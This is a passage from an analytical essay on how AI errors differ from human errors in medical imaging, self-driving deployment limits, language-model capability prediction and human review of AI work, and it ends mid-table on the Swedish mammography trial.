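Reading medical images involves no conversation, so it allows a more direct comparison of what people and machines find hard. Makino and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, blurred mammograms by different amounts and measured how much worse radiologists and neural networks became at recognising cancer. Blurring removes fine detail first. If it lowers the network's accuracy but not the radiologist's, the network must have been using detail that the radiologist ignored.

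Radiologists and the networks used different features to judge soft-tissue lesions, which are masses and distortions in the breast. The networks relied on fine detail, much of it outside the areas that radiologists found most suspicious. For tiny calcium deposits, the other main sign of cancer on a mammogram, it was unclear whether the features differed. The researchers could see the difference for soft tissue only when they analysed the two kinds of lesion separately. The networks are several generations old, but the result shows that a network can be about as accurate as a radiologist and still make mistakes on different images.

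Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Invasive Breast Cancers Missed by AI Screening of Mammograms*, looked at the errors themselves. A commercial AI program missed 154 of 1,097 cancers, or 14%. Radiologists who reviewed the missed ones judged that 95 (62%) were visible enough to act on. The reasons for those misses were:

- dense breast tissue, in 56 cases
- a position outside the main breast tissue, in 22
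- a distortion in the structure of the breast without a clear lump, in 12
- faint calcium deposits, in 5

Dense tissue also hides cancers from radiologists, so more than half of these misses are where a radiologist would expect them. But a person who looks near the edge of the image may see a lump there without much trouble. The review can't show how many of the 95 a radiologist would have caught in practice. Screening finds cancer in only a few women per thousand, and a tired radiologist near the end of a session is less alert than one reviewing known cancers.

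### Why good advice didn't help radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023), seeing an AI program's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, even though the program was more accurate than most of them. The study tested the idea that people and machines should do better together than either does alone if they miss different things. It had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the predictions. Giving them the patient's clinical history did improve their average accuracy.

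The predictions helped when the program gave a disease a very high or very low probability and did harm when the probability was in between, and these two effects roughly cancelled out in the average. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' probabilities with the ones that Bayes' rule would give. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both were based on the same image.

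An invented case shows how these mistakes interact. A patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely with pneumonia as without it, so the odds become 4 to 9, or 31%. The program then flags the image, which it does six times as often for patients with pneumonia as for those without. The radiologist gives the flag only half its proper weight, multiplying the odds by the square root of 6 instead of 6, and reaches 52%.

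| What the program noticed | Correct probability | Radiologist's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Something the radiologist didn't see | 73% | 52% |
| Mostly the same shadow (so the flag multiplies the odds by only 1.5) | 40% | 52% |

The same habit makes the radiologist too doubtful in one case and too confident in the other. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would help in the first case but hurt in the second. They would need to know whether the program tends to go wrong on the same images as they do. This is difficulty concordance between one doctor and one machine, and almost no one working in a hospital has information about it.

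Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them share it. Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* that years of experience, specialist training and familiarity with AI tools didn't reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from AI help. A hospital that gave the program only to its junior radiologists, assuming they find X-rays harder, might gain nothing.

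### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, a period that ended in the autumn of 2026.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. The average radiologist earned about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI programs for radiology, yet only 48% of radiologists in a 2024 survey used AI. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had made his prediction too broad and had meant only image analysis.

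Reading images takes up only about 36% of a radiologist's time, by one estimate that Mousa cites. The rest goes to other work, such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI halved reading time, it would save 18% of a radiologist's hours. A 22% rise in the number of scans would use up that saving if the other work grew at the same rate. Cheaper and faster reading could itself lead doctors to order more scans.

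Hinton expected machines to master X-ray reading early even though it takes people years to learn, so his forecast was not an ordinary case of human projection. It was a fair guess about many narrow tasks, and Narayanan's remark that nobody has found one where radiologists still outperform AI suggests it was better than its reputation. The forecast failed because it treated the most visibly difficult part of the job as the whole job. Law, insurance and hospital budgets also keep radiologists employed, perhaps for years after a machine could do all their work, so the employment figures are not enough to tell which of the remaining parts would be hard for AI.

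## Starting with the easy cases: staged deployment and operating limits

A developer who doesn't know where a system will fail can limit the damage by deploying it first where failures are unlikely or would do little harm, fixing whatever goes wrong, and then moving on to other conditions. This staged deployment exposes few people to the system while little is known about it, and provides evidence for deciding what to do next.

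A developer can choose a first stage because the system will rarely fail there, or because its failures will do little harm. If the system almost never fails, it does little harm, but the developer also learns little about its weaknesses. If failures do little harm, the developer can learn faster by choosing difficult conditions. Self-driving companies limit the harm from failures by putting a trained driver behind the wheel. Aurora, an American self-driving truck company, had covered more than 3.3 million miles with customers' freight by mid-2025, but only about 20,000 miles without a driver, according to its *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025).

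Staging limits harm only if the order of the stages follows machine difficulty or stakes. Suppose a machine fails on 2% of the cases people find easy and 0.5% of the cases they find hard. If every failure costs $100, starting with the easy cases makes the first stage four times as costly as starting with the hard ones. But if a failure on a hard case costs $1,000, the expected loss is $2 per easy case and $5 per hard case, so the easy cases should come first. Tasks that people find hard are often dangerous too, so a developer who goes by human difficulty may get the order right only because difficulty happens to match the stakes.

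Success in one stage must also be evidence about how the system will perform in the next. Otherwise, staging only delays the all-or-nothing adoption that Dreyfuss and Raux described.

### Writing the limits down

Driverless taxi companies in California need the DMV to approve their operational design domain, the written limits on where and when their cars may drive. They also need a passenger safety plan that satisfies the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) sets out the limits that the DMV approved in November 2025:

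| Heading | What the limits allow |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types that a taxi or delivery service can reach, including freeways, rural roads and car parks |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | All hours |
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California |
| Changing restrictions | Waymo may tighten any of these limits for some or all cars |

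Within the mapped area, these limits exclude almost nothing except snow and ice. Apart from the map, they match the limits the DMV approved in March 2025, eight months before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public. So the permit allowed freeway driving at any speed while Waymo still restricted driverless freeway trips to employees and their guests. Waymo set the actual stages of deployment itself, and the filing doesn't list them.

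Waymo designs its cars to reach a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling over, when they meet conditions outside their limits. This works only if the car can detect that it is outside those limits. Waymo can check a forecast for snow, but a car that doesn't recognise a row of cones can't use them as a signal to stop. The written limits also don't mention road works, so a coned-off lane counts as part of the freeway.

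Some limits don't depend on what the car recognises. Under rules that California announced in April 2026, local officials can electronically fence driverless cars out of an area during an emergency (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*).

### Traffic jams first

International rules for automated driving in private cars started with motorways. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates within its lane without the driver's input. The original version took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. It allowed the system to work at up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate traffic in opposite directions. Cars on such roads rarely go that slowly except in heavy traffic, so in practice the first stage mainly covered driving in traffic jams.

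Human difficulty, machine difficulty and stakes all favor starting with slow traffic. Following a slow queue is easy for people. It is also easier for the machine, because a slow car stops in a much shorter distance, so its sensors don't have to detect obstacles as far ahead. And a crash at low speed does less harm. We therefore can't tell from the order which of the three considerations the officials relied on.

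From January 2023, an amended version raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records that a working group was already discussing the proposal in May 2022, 16 months after the original rules took effect. That left little time to gather results from public roads, so the second stage was probably based more on planning and testing than on a long record of safe driving in traffic jams.

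The regulation also ties the system's maximum permitted speed to what its sensors can detect in the current conditions, so fog lowers the limit. This is closer to a measure of machine difficulty than "motorway" or "good weather", but it covers only how far the sensors reach, so a car could detect a line of cones from far away and still misinterpret them.

### Starting at night

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, began at night, when people find driving hardest. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides in up to 30 cars in part of San Francisco. The cars could operate only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and at up to 30 mph. They could not operate in heavy rain or fog.

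Human drivers crash more often per mile late at night, so this order reverses the ranking by human difficulty. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) bases the order on exposure and stakes, since traffic is lighter at night and Cruise would drive slowly and stay out of the dense downtown core. Officials had too little data to rank conditions by failure rate. Automated cars in the state's pilot programmes had covered fewer than 2 million miles in passenger service, and Cruise accounted for under 1% of those. CPUC staff wrote that they couldn't describe the net effect of automated cars on safety.

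The limits also reflected what each company had applied for. In February 2022, Cruise and Waymo received permits for paid rides with a safety driver. Waymo could operate at any hour and at up to 65 mph, while Cruise had the same night hours and 30 mph limit as in its later driverless permit, according to IoT World Today's *AV companies can charge passengers for rides under limited circumstances* (2022). Neither could drive in heavy fog or rain. The differences in hours and speed suggest that general beliefs about difficulty did not determine the limits.

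The CPUC required Cruise to submit a new safety plan before changing the hours, area, types of road, speeds or weather conditions it operated in. Cruise objected that this would not improve safety, but the CPUC kept the rule. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* records that Cruise asked in December 2022 to cover the whole city at any time of day. The CPUC agreed in August 2023.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in downtown San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors abandoned the robotaxi business in December 2024.

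The accident happened downtown at about 9.30 p.m., so the limits in Cruise's first driverless permit would have kept the car away. But the software could have made the same mistake within those limits. It pulled over, which is usually the safe thing to do after a minor collision, with a person under the car, and it could have done that at 11 p.m. on a quiet street, well under 30 mph. Limits on hours, speed and weather can make such an accident less likely by reducing collisions, but they don't change what the car does after one.

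### Daylight, darkness and rain

Aurora's rollout more closely followed the order of difficulty for human drivers. Its driverless trucks began running between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, in daylight and clear weather. The second software release allowed driving at night, the third added El Paso, and the fourth, announced in February 2026, allowed rain, fog and heavy wind (Aurora, 2026).

Night is a serious obstacle for human truck drivers. Aurora (2025) says 37% of fatal large-truck crashes happen at night, and attributes the high figure to poor visibility and tiredness. Aurora says its lidar can detect objects in the dark from more than 450 metres away. The company approved night driving three months after the launch, sooner than it had expected. That suggests darkness was less of a problem for the trucks than for people, though not by how much. Rain is harder for both, because drops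 on a windscreen obscure a person's view and drops in the air scatter a lidar's laser light.

The delay in allowing the trucks to drive in bad weather greatly limited the service. According to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), weather restricted its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. If the trucks could already have driven safely in some of that weather, customers lost service without any gain in safety. But nobody could have known the trucks were safe in those conditions without tests, and a loaded truck does far more damage in a crash than a car.

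Aurora's trucks also started on freeways, when Waymo was not yet taking public riders on them. The companies' businesses explain this difference better than beliefs about difficulty do. Long-distance freight travels mainly by freeway, while a taxi company can serve plenty of customers on city streets.

By January 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven more than 250,000 driverless miles without a collision that the company attributed to its system. Trucking Dive reported that an observer rode in the front seat because Paccar, the truck maker, was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora said the trucks could drive without the observer's help. In July, Aurora (2026) announced a second generation of driverless trucks and said it was in a position to have hundreds on the road within the year. The collision record is good, but most of the 250,000 miles came before the release that allowed the trucks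 to drive in rain, so it is weak evidence of how they perform in those conditions.

### What a clean record proves

A simple calculation shows how much a failure-free stage can prove. If serious failures happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving N miles without one is e^(−λN). The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

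A million miles without a serious failure therefore means a rate of no more than about 3 per million miles. For Aurora's 250,000 driverless miles, the limit is 12 per million. Aurora had driven about 20,000 of those miles by the end of June 2025, shortly before it added night driving, and the limit for that distance is 150 per million. It also had evidence from supervised miles and other tests.

These limits apply only to the mix of conditions in which the vehicles drove. Suppose the million miles included just five encounters with a coned-off lane, and the car handled all of them well. If the car fails at a fraction q of closures, the chance of five successes is (1 − q)⁵, which falls to 5% when q is 45%. A car that fails at almost half of all closures could therefore drive the million miles without failing at one.

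| Closures passed without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Miles needed, at five closures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 1 million |
| 30 | 9.5% | 6 million |
| 300 | 1% | 60 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 600 million |

The danger comes when the next stage has more closures. If the car actually fails at 30% of them, it has a 17% chance of getting through the first million miles without a failure. On roads with 100 closures per million miles, the same car would fail about 30 times per million miles, ten times the limit inferred from its clean record.

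Driving with a human supervisor may leave the same gap. Waymo notes in its California filing that its trained drivers are more likely to take over in unusual traffic. Taking over is sensible, but it prevents developers from seeing what the car would have done. They can fill part of the gap by simulating the rest of the encounter or by staging closures on a test track, where they can run hundreds in a week.

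The uncertainty is greater than the table shows. Five cars passing the same set of cones provide less information than five cars passing different sets. Software updates also make the old miles weaker evidence about the new system, and Aurora changed its software each time it opened a new stage. Regulators would learn more from how many closures, emergency vehicles and flooded roads a fleet had met, and how many times it failed at each, than from its total mileage.

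### Hard features inside easy categories

People name conditions by the differences that matter to them. "Highway" excludes pedestrians and crossing traffic, which make driving hard for people, but it includes lane closures. "Good weather" includes the sunny morning after a storm, when a street may still be under water. A category can be easy on average for both people and machines and still include a situation the machine can't handle.

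The UN officials dealt with this problem on motorways by keeping a person in the car. Their regulation lists events that are very likely to happen but that the system can't know about in advance, including road construction, bad weather, missing lane markings and approaching police or emergency vehicles. The system may then ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car acts to reduce the risk, for example by stopping. A driverless taxi has nobody to hand over to, and Waymo's cars had trouble with road works and a police traffic break on Californian freeways. These difficulties were therefore known years earlier, even though motorways sounded like a simple place to start.

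Office work has the same problem. Suppose an insurer lets a chatbot handle changes of address because it considers them simple. One customer has just left a violent partner who is on the same policy. An experienced clerk would make sure the confirmation letter didn't go to the partner, but the chatbot might follow the standard procedure. The request would be short and clearly worded, so the insurer couldn't identify it by looking for complicated messages.

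Narrowing the category may not help, as some invented figures show. Out of 10,000 simple enquiries, 100 contain a feature that makes the chatbot fail half the time, and it fails on 0.1% of the rest. It makes about 60 errors, 50 of them on those 100 enquiries. If the feature is unrelated to length, restricting the chatbot to the shortest half of the enquiries would halve its errors but also its work. Sending the 100 enquiries to a person would remove more than 80% of the errors and only 1% of the work.

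Cruise's first driverless permit contained a limit of this more precise kind. Its cars could not use certain tram crossings, including those where no sign or signal determines when a tram must give way. Such limits can become a burden as a service grows. San Francisco has more than 400 passive light rail crossings, according to the city's transport agency, SFMTA, in its comments on Cruise's expansion. Someone also has to think of the relevant feature before setting such a limit, and tram crossings were much easier to foresee than a pedestrian trapped under a stopped car.

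### Letting a program report normal X-rays

A developer can also use the machine's own output to choose which cases it handles. Hospitals take many chest X-rays that turn out to be normal, and radiologists read these quickly. If a program could reliably pick out the normal ones and report them on its own, radiologists would have more time for the others.

Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, tested this on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. The program, Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, scores each image from 0 to 100 on each of ten abnormalities. The researchers called an image normal if its highest score was below a threshold. They tried the manufacturer's threshold and a more cautious one, and compared the results with the judgment of three chest radiologists.

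| Radiologists' judgment | All images | Called normal, cautious threshold | Called normal, manufacturer's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 479 | 254 | 442 |
| Abnormal but clinically irrelevant | 332 | 45 | 202 |
| Clinically relevant | 339 | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent | 501 | 4 | 28 |
| Critical | 19 | 0 | 0 |

With the cautious threshold, the program would have taken over about 15% of all the chest X-rays, including types the researchers hadn't tested. With the manufacturer's threshold, the share would have risen to 36%, but the program would have missed seven times as many urgent findings. The share of working time saved would be smaller than these percentages, because normal images are the quickest to read.

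Most of the 60 errors at the cautious threshold were harmless, and the four urgent ones varied in severity. One was a lymph node that earlier scans had shown to be stable. Another was suspected minor scarring from tuberculosis, and the third was a small shadow that no CT scan confirmed. The fourth was a mass near the root of the left lung that a CT scan confirmed and all three radiologists had called urgent.

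Schalekamp and colleagues suggest that the program may have missed the mass because it checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. The program looks for ten specific abnormalities, whereas a radiologist who calls an X-ray normal has looked for anything wrong. A low score therefore meant "normal" only if the patient had nothing else. A more cautious threshold reduces errors about those ten abnormalities, but it can't be relied on to catch other abnormalities.

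The absence of critical misses is also only weakly reassuring, because there were just 19 critical cases. A program that misses 15% of critical cases would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 19. The researchers also chose the cautious threshold using the same images they used to report the results, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

Radiologists miss abnormalities too. In an earlier study that Schalekamp and colleagues cite, radiologists caught 93.5% of critical abnormalities in their original reports. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, a program rechecked 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported, and hospital radiologists confirmed 35 relevant misses, or 0.1%. Lunit's program had 15 relevant or urgent misses at the cautious threshold, or 0.9% of the images in the test. This comparison is biased in the radiologists' favour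 because the recheck could count only the misses that its program flagged. The two studies may also have judged relevance differently.

This plan starts with images that people find easy, but the program's scores determine which ones it takes, and the score threshold can depend on how serious a miss would be. The study tested the program only on old images, and the program was not approved to report X-rays on its own, so the study can't show what would happen to patients if it did.

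### Limits based on measured abilities

An X-ray program has ten scores, but a general-purpose language model may face thousands of kinds of question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called ADeLe that could help set limits for such models. The paper has the same first author as the 2024 *Nature* study of easy and hard questions and, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, has also been published in *Nature*.

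ADeLe rates the demands of each question on 18 scales. These cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, five areas of knowledge, how unusual the question is, and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. For example, a puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has secretly moved might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model assigns the ratings using written instructions, and the researchers checked a sample against human judgments.

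A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has an ability of 2 in some area and a question requires 4, the model will probably fail, and its owner can see why. To make more accurate predictions, the researchers trained a simple statistical program on the ratings, each model's past results, and a measure of how hard it is to guess the answer.

They tested this on 15 models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The main measure was AUROC, the same statistic as the AUC that Vafa and colleagues used. Here it is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. An owner who knew only the model's average score would get an AUROC no better than 0.5.

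| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Language model trained to predict success | Simple statistics of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

ADeLe's advantage is greatest on unfamiliar work, where a company would need it most. Its predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar questions and 4 points on new benchmarks. Once someone has rated the questions, the method needs little computing power. Training the program for one model took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a specialised chip for the language-model predictor.

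These results are good enough to help choose work for a model, but they don't establish a safe region. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, got 84% of the questions right. Predictions of its success had an AUROC of 0.85 on familiar questions and 0.71 on new benchmarks. The table below estimates how many errors would remain if o1's owner gave it only the questions with the highest predicted chance of success. It assumes o1 is right 84% of the time on both kinds of question, and that the predictions for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

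| Questions given to the model | Errors, familiar questions | Errors, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16% | 16% |
| Most promising half | 3% | 8% |
| Most promising tenth | 0.6% | 4% |

On familiar questions, the owner could get the error rate below 1% by giving the AI only the most promising 10% of the work. On a new benchmark, about 1 in 25 answers would be wrong even in the most promising 10%. An owner who needed greater reliability would first have to collect results on the new kind of work, as staged deployment does.

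Microsoft says the method predicts the performance of models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. In the 2025 paper, 0.88 and 0.87 are these models' AUROCs on familiar questions, so the figure may be an AUROC rather than the share of correct predictions. The difference matters when setting limits because a method can have high accuracy without identifying any failures. For o1, always predicting success would be right on 84% of questions.

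ADeLe also gives some support to human intuition. Its scales describe demands that people recognise, such as reasoning and specialist knowledge, and models failed more often as most of these demands rose. But people usually don't have a good idea of how much each demand matters for a particular model. They might also overlook features such as how unusual a question is, which can matter if the model has memorised common questions.

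The study included few extremely difficult questions, few tasks that require a model to act over many steps, and none involving images or robots. Its models are also out of date, and finding the limits of stronger ones will require harder questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues say other researchers can add scales, and one for conflicting traffic signals or confidential addresses would not be hard to write. But someone would first have to notice that such a feature causes failures, and a model's scores on the existing 18 scales might not reveal this.

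## Where people check the machine's work

An organisation that can't check everything an AI system produces will be tempted to check the work that people find hard. This is sensible if the system makes more of its errors on that work and the checkers can catch them.

### How managers rank the work

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) tested whether the apparent complexity of a task affects where managers would use AI and how much they want people to review its work. In summer 2026, they asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in work that entry-level staff usually do. About half the managers, chosen at random, read about standardised tasks such as maintaining data or answering recurring enquiries. The rest read about complex tasks that require judgment and knowledge of context, such as interpreting information or preparing individual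 recommendations. Everyone then answered the same two questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Average for standardised tasks | Change for complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of using AI instead of hiring someone | 3.21 | −0.54 |
| Importance of a person reviewing the AI's results | 4.32 | +0.15 |

The experiment is good evidence that managers consider complexity when deciding where to use AI, but weaker evidence about oversight. Managers already rated review as very important for standardised tasks, which left little room for a higher rating, and the task description explained less than 1% of the variation in their answers.

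The ratings also don't show how firms divide their reviewing time, which Rost and Stephany didn't observe. A manager can give both kinds of work a 5, but an employee can't spend the same hour reviewing both recommendations and data entry.

The managers may also have been thinking about stakes. A bad recommendation to a client could do more harm than a wrong entry in a database, even if the AI made both mistakes equally often. Rost and Stephany had predicted the result partly because errors in complex work may be more harmful and harder to detect. But although checking is worth more when errors do more harm, it is worth less when the checker will probably miss them.

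### What a check is worth

Difficulty is a stand-in for something a manager could estimate directly:

value of a check = chance of an error × chance of catching it × cost of the error

Suppose a firm's AI system does both complex and routine work, and an error does the same harm in either. The system gets 10% of the complex cases wrong, and a checker catches 40% of those errors. It gets 3% of the routine cases wrong, and a checker catches 90% of those. On average, checking 100 complex cases corrects 4 errors, while checking 100 routine cases corrects 2.7. The firm should therefore check the complex work first, as intuition suggests.

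Suppose the firm buys a better model that gets only 6% of complex cases wrong but is no better than the old one on routine cases. A hundred checks of complex work now yield 2.4 corrections, compared with 2.7 for routine work, so the firm should check routine work first. Complex work still has twice the error rate, so a manager who looked only at error rates would keep checking it first. At these catch rates, complex work should come first only if its error rate is more than 2.25 times that of routine work, which here means above 6.75%.

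| Complex work | Value of 100 complex checks | Value of 100 routine checks | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% errors | 4.0 | 2.7 | Complex |
| 6% errors | 2.4 | 2.7 | Routine |
| 6% errors, each costing twice as much | 4.8 | 2.7 | Complex |

As the last row shows, higher stakes can outweigh a low chance of catching the error, so the human ranking may often be right in practice.

Checking time can reverse the order again. If a complex check takes 30 minutes and a routine one takes five, a reviewer can do 20 complex checks or 120 routine ones in ten hours. In the original example, with 10% errors and equal costs, the complex checks would yield 0.8 corrections and the routine ones 3.2.

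Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, include the costs of checking and repair in a mathematical model of a worker who delegates to AI. The worker's gain from checking with effort s is

(1 − pₐ) × φ(s) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] − C_v(s)

Here 1 − pₐ is the chance that the AI is wrong, and φ(s) is the chance that the worker notices the error. Succeeding instead of failing is worth b + ℓ, the benefit gained plus the loss avoided. A worker who finds an error has to redo the task, which succeeds with probability p_w and costs C_w. Checking costs C_v(s).

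The simple rule leaves out p_w, the chance that the person who catches an error can also fix it. This omission matters most for complex work. If checkers in the example could fix only 70% of the errors they caught in complex work, corrections there would fall from 4.0 to 2.8, barely more than for routine work.

Under the formula, a firm may also get less checking than it wants, because the worker weighs the effort against a personal gain or loss that may be much smaller than the firm's. Huang and colleagues prove that a fully rational worker can therefore delegate more and check less than the employer would like. They also cite evidence that people rely more on AI for harder tasks, even where it is less accurate, and that their checking gets worse with complexity and time pressure. The 40% in the example is invented, but the reason for a low figure is realistic, since people in Zhou and colleagues'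 study often accepted wrong answers.

If the AI is often wrong and checkers rarely notice, the remedy may be to have a person do the task from the start.

### Separating the machine's errors from people's

Whether to defer a case to a person should depend on who is more likely to get it wrong, the person or the machine. A rule that sends people all the hard cases confuses what is hard for people with what is hard for the machine.

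Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, worked this out for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Doctors look at a photograph of the eye and decide whether the patient needs a specialist. A neural network made the same decision. Several doctors had graded each test photograph separately. A group of doctors had also discussed each photograph and agreed on a grade, which served as the right answer.

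For each photograph, the researchers measured human error as the share of individual doctors whose grade differed from the agreed one, and they estimated the network's chance of error. The network was better overall, but on about 5% of the photographs the doctors were less likely to be wrong.

A hospital can't measure either error for a new patient, because it doesn't know the right answer. Raghu and colleagues therefore trained two more networks, one to predict whether doctors would disagree about a photograph and one to predict whether the first network would get it wrong. They ranked the photographs by the difference between the two predictions and gave the first network those where its predicted advantage over doctors was greatest. Doctors then had more time for the rest, so several could look at the same photograph.

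An example with four invented photographs shows how this differs from sorting by human difficulty. Suppose that automation frees enough time for three doctors to read each remaining photograph and decide by majority vote, and that the doctors make mistakes independently.

| Photograph | One doctor wrong | Majority of three wrong | Network wrong | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 22% | 5% | Network |
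| B | 2% | 0.1% | 15% | Doctors |
| C | 1% | 0.03% | 1% | Network |
| D | 30% | 22% | 30% | Doctors |

A and D are equally hard for doctors, but only D should go to them. B looks about as easy as C, but giving it to the network would be a serious mistake. C should go to the network even though doctors are slightly better at it, because their time does more good elsewhere.

In the study, doctors working alone made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs and the network on 4%. Dividing the work between them reduced errors to about 3.5%. Raghu and colleagues searched for the best division on the test photographs, so the last figure may be slightly too low, but they found the same pattern in a second dataset. When they ranked the photographs by the true errors instead of the predicted ones, the gains were considerably larger. A hospital might therefore gain more from better predictions of when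 the doctors or the network will be wrong than from a slightly more accurate network.

The ranking also identified a group, 44% of the photographs, on which the network made no errors. This group resembles the safe low-difficulty region that the language models of 2023 mostly lacked, but the researchers found it by predicting errors rather than by asking what people find easy. Even a hospital that considered a machine's error ten times as bad as a doctor's could leave this group to the machine, if the result held for new patients.

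### Learning when to defer

Hospitals often buy AI programs that they can't alter or inspect. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, designed a deferral system for this situation, called CoDoC, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. It uses only the program's confidence score, a number that rises with the apparent likelihood of disease. The method works as follows:

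1. The hospital collects past cases with the program's score, the clinicians' decision, and the true diagnosis from a later test such as a biopsy.
2. CoDoC estimates how often the program and the clinicians are right at each score. Cancers are rare, so it smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid drawing conclusions from a handful of patients.
3. It finds the range of scores in which clinicians do better, given how the hospital weighs missed cancers against false alarms.
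4. When a new patient's score falls in that range, clinicians make the diagnosis in the usual way, without the program. Otherwise the program decides.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women screened for breast cancer in England. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there, with a third opinion if necessary.

| | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
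|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Radiologists | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to give fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The detection rates look low because the total includes every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, some of which may not have been visible at screening. With either setting, CoDoC did better than the program alone on both measures and saved about 1.4 human readings per woman. It also avoids the problem Agarwal and colleagues found when radiologists had to weigh an AI's advice against their own opinion, because either the AI or the radiologists decide each case.

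However, the researchers calculated these results from old records, and no patient's care depended on them. For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms with only three of five commercial programs. With the other two, the researchers showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement. Deferral by score works only if clinicians do better than the program at some scores, and a program's mistakes may not be concentrated at any particular score.

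### When the machine is confidently wrong

A deferral rule based on confidence can't catch an error that the machine makes with high confidence. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives an idea of how often such errors occur in mammography. The researchers ran an AI system on 13,896 examinations, including 1,254 with cancer, and the system scored each examination from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. It scored 80% of the cancers at 10, but scored 26 cancers at 1.

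Radiologists also missed most of those 26, finding only three at screening. The other 23 came to light later, and some may not have been visible in the image. The three that radiologists found are the clearest examples of a confident machine error that a person avoided.

A clinic that let the system clear everything with a score of 7 or below would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening. The share is small, but those women would have received a clean result. The psychiatric triage chatbots also reported high confidence when they missed emergencies, so the problem is not limited to images.

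Having people review the cases that look hard to them wouldn't reliably solve this either. It would help only if the cases the machine gets wrong also look hard to people. If the machine's confidence is high and the case looks routine, neither rule sends it for review.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers in Sweden tested how to divide human attention by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported interim results for the first 80,000 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

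In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the program also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher. A radiologist made the decision in every case.

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
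|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

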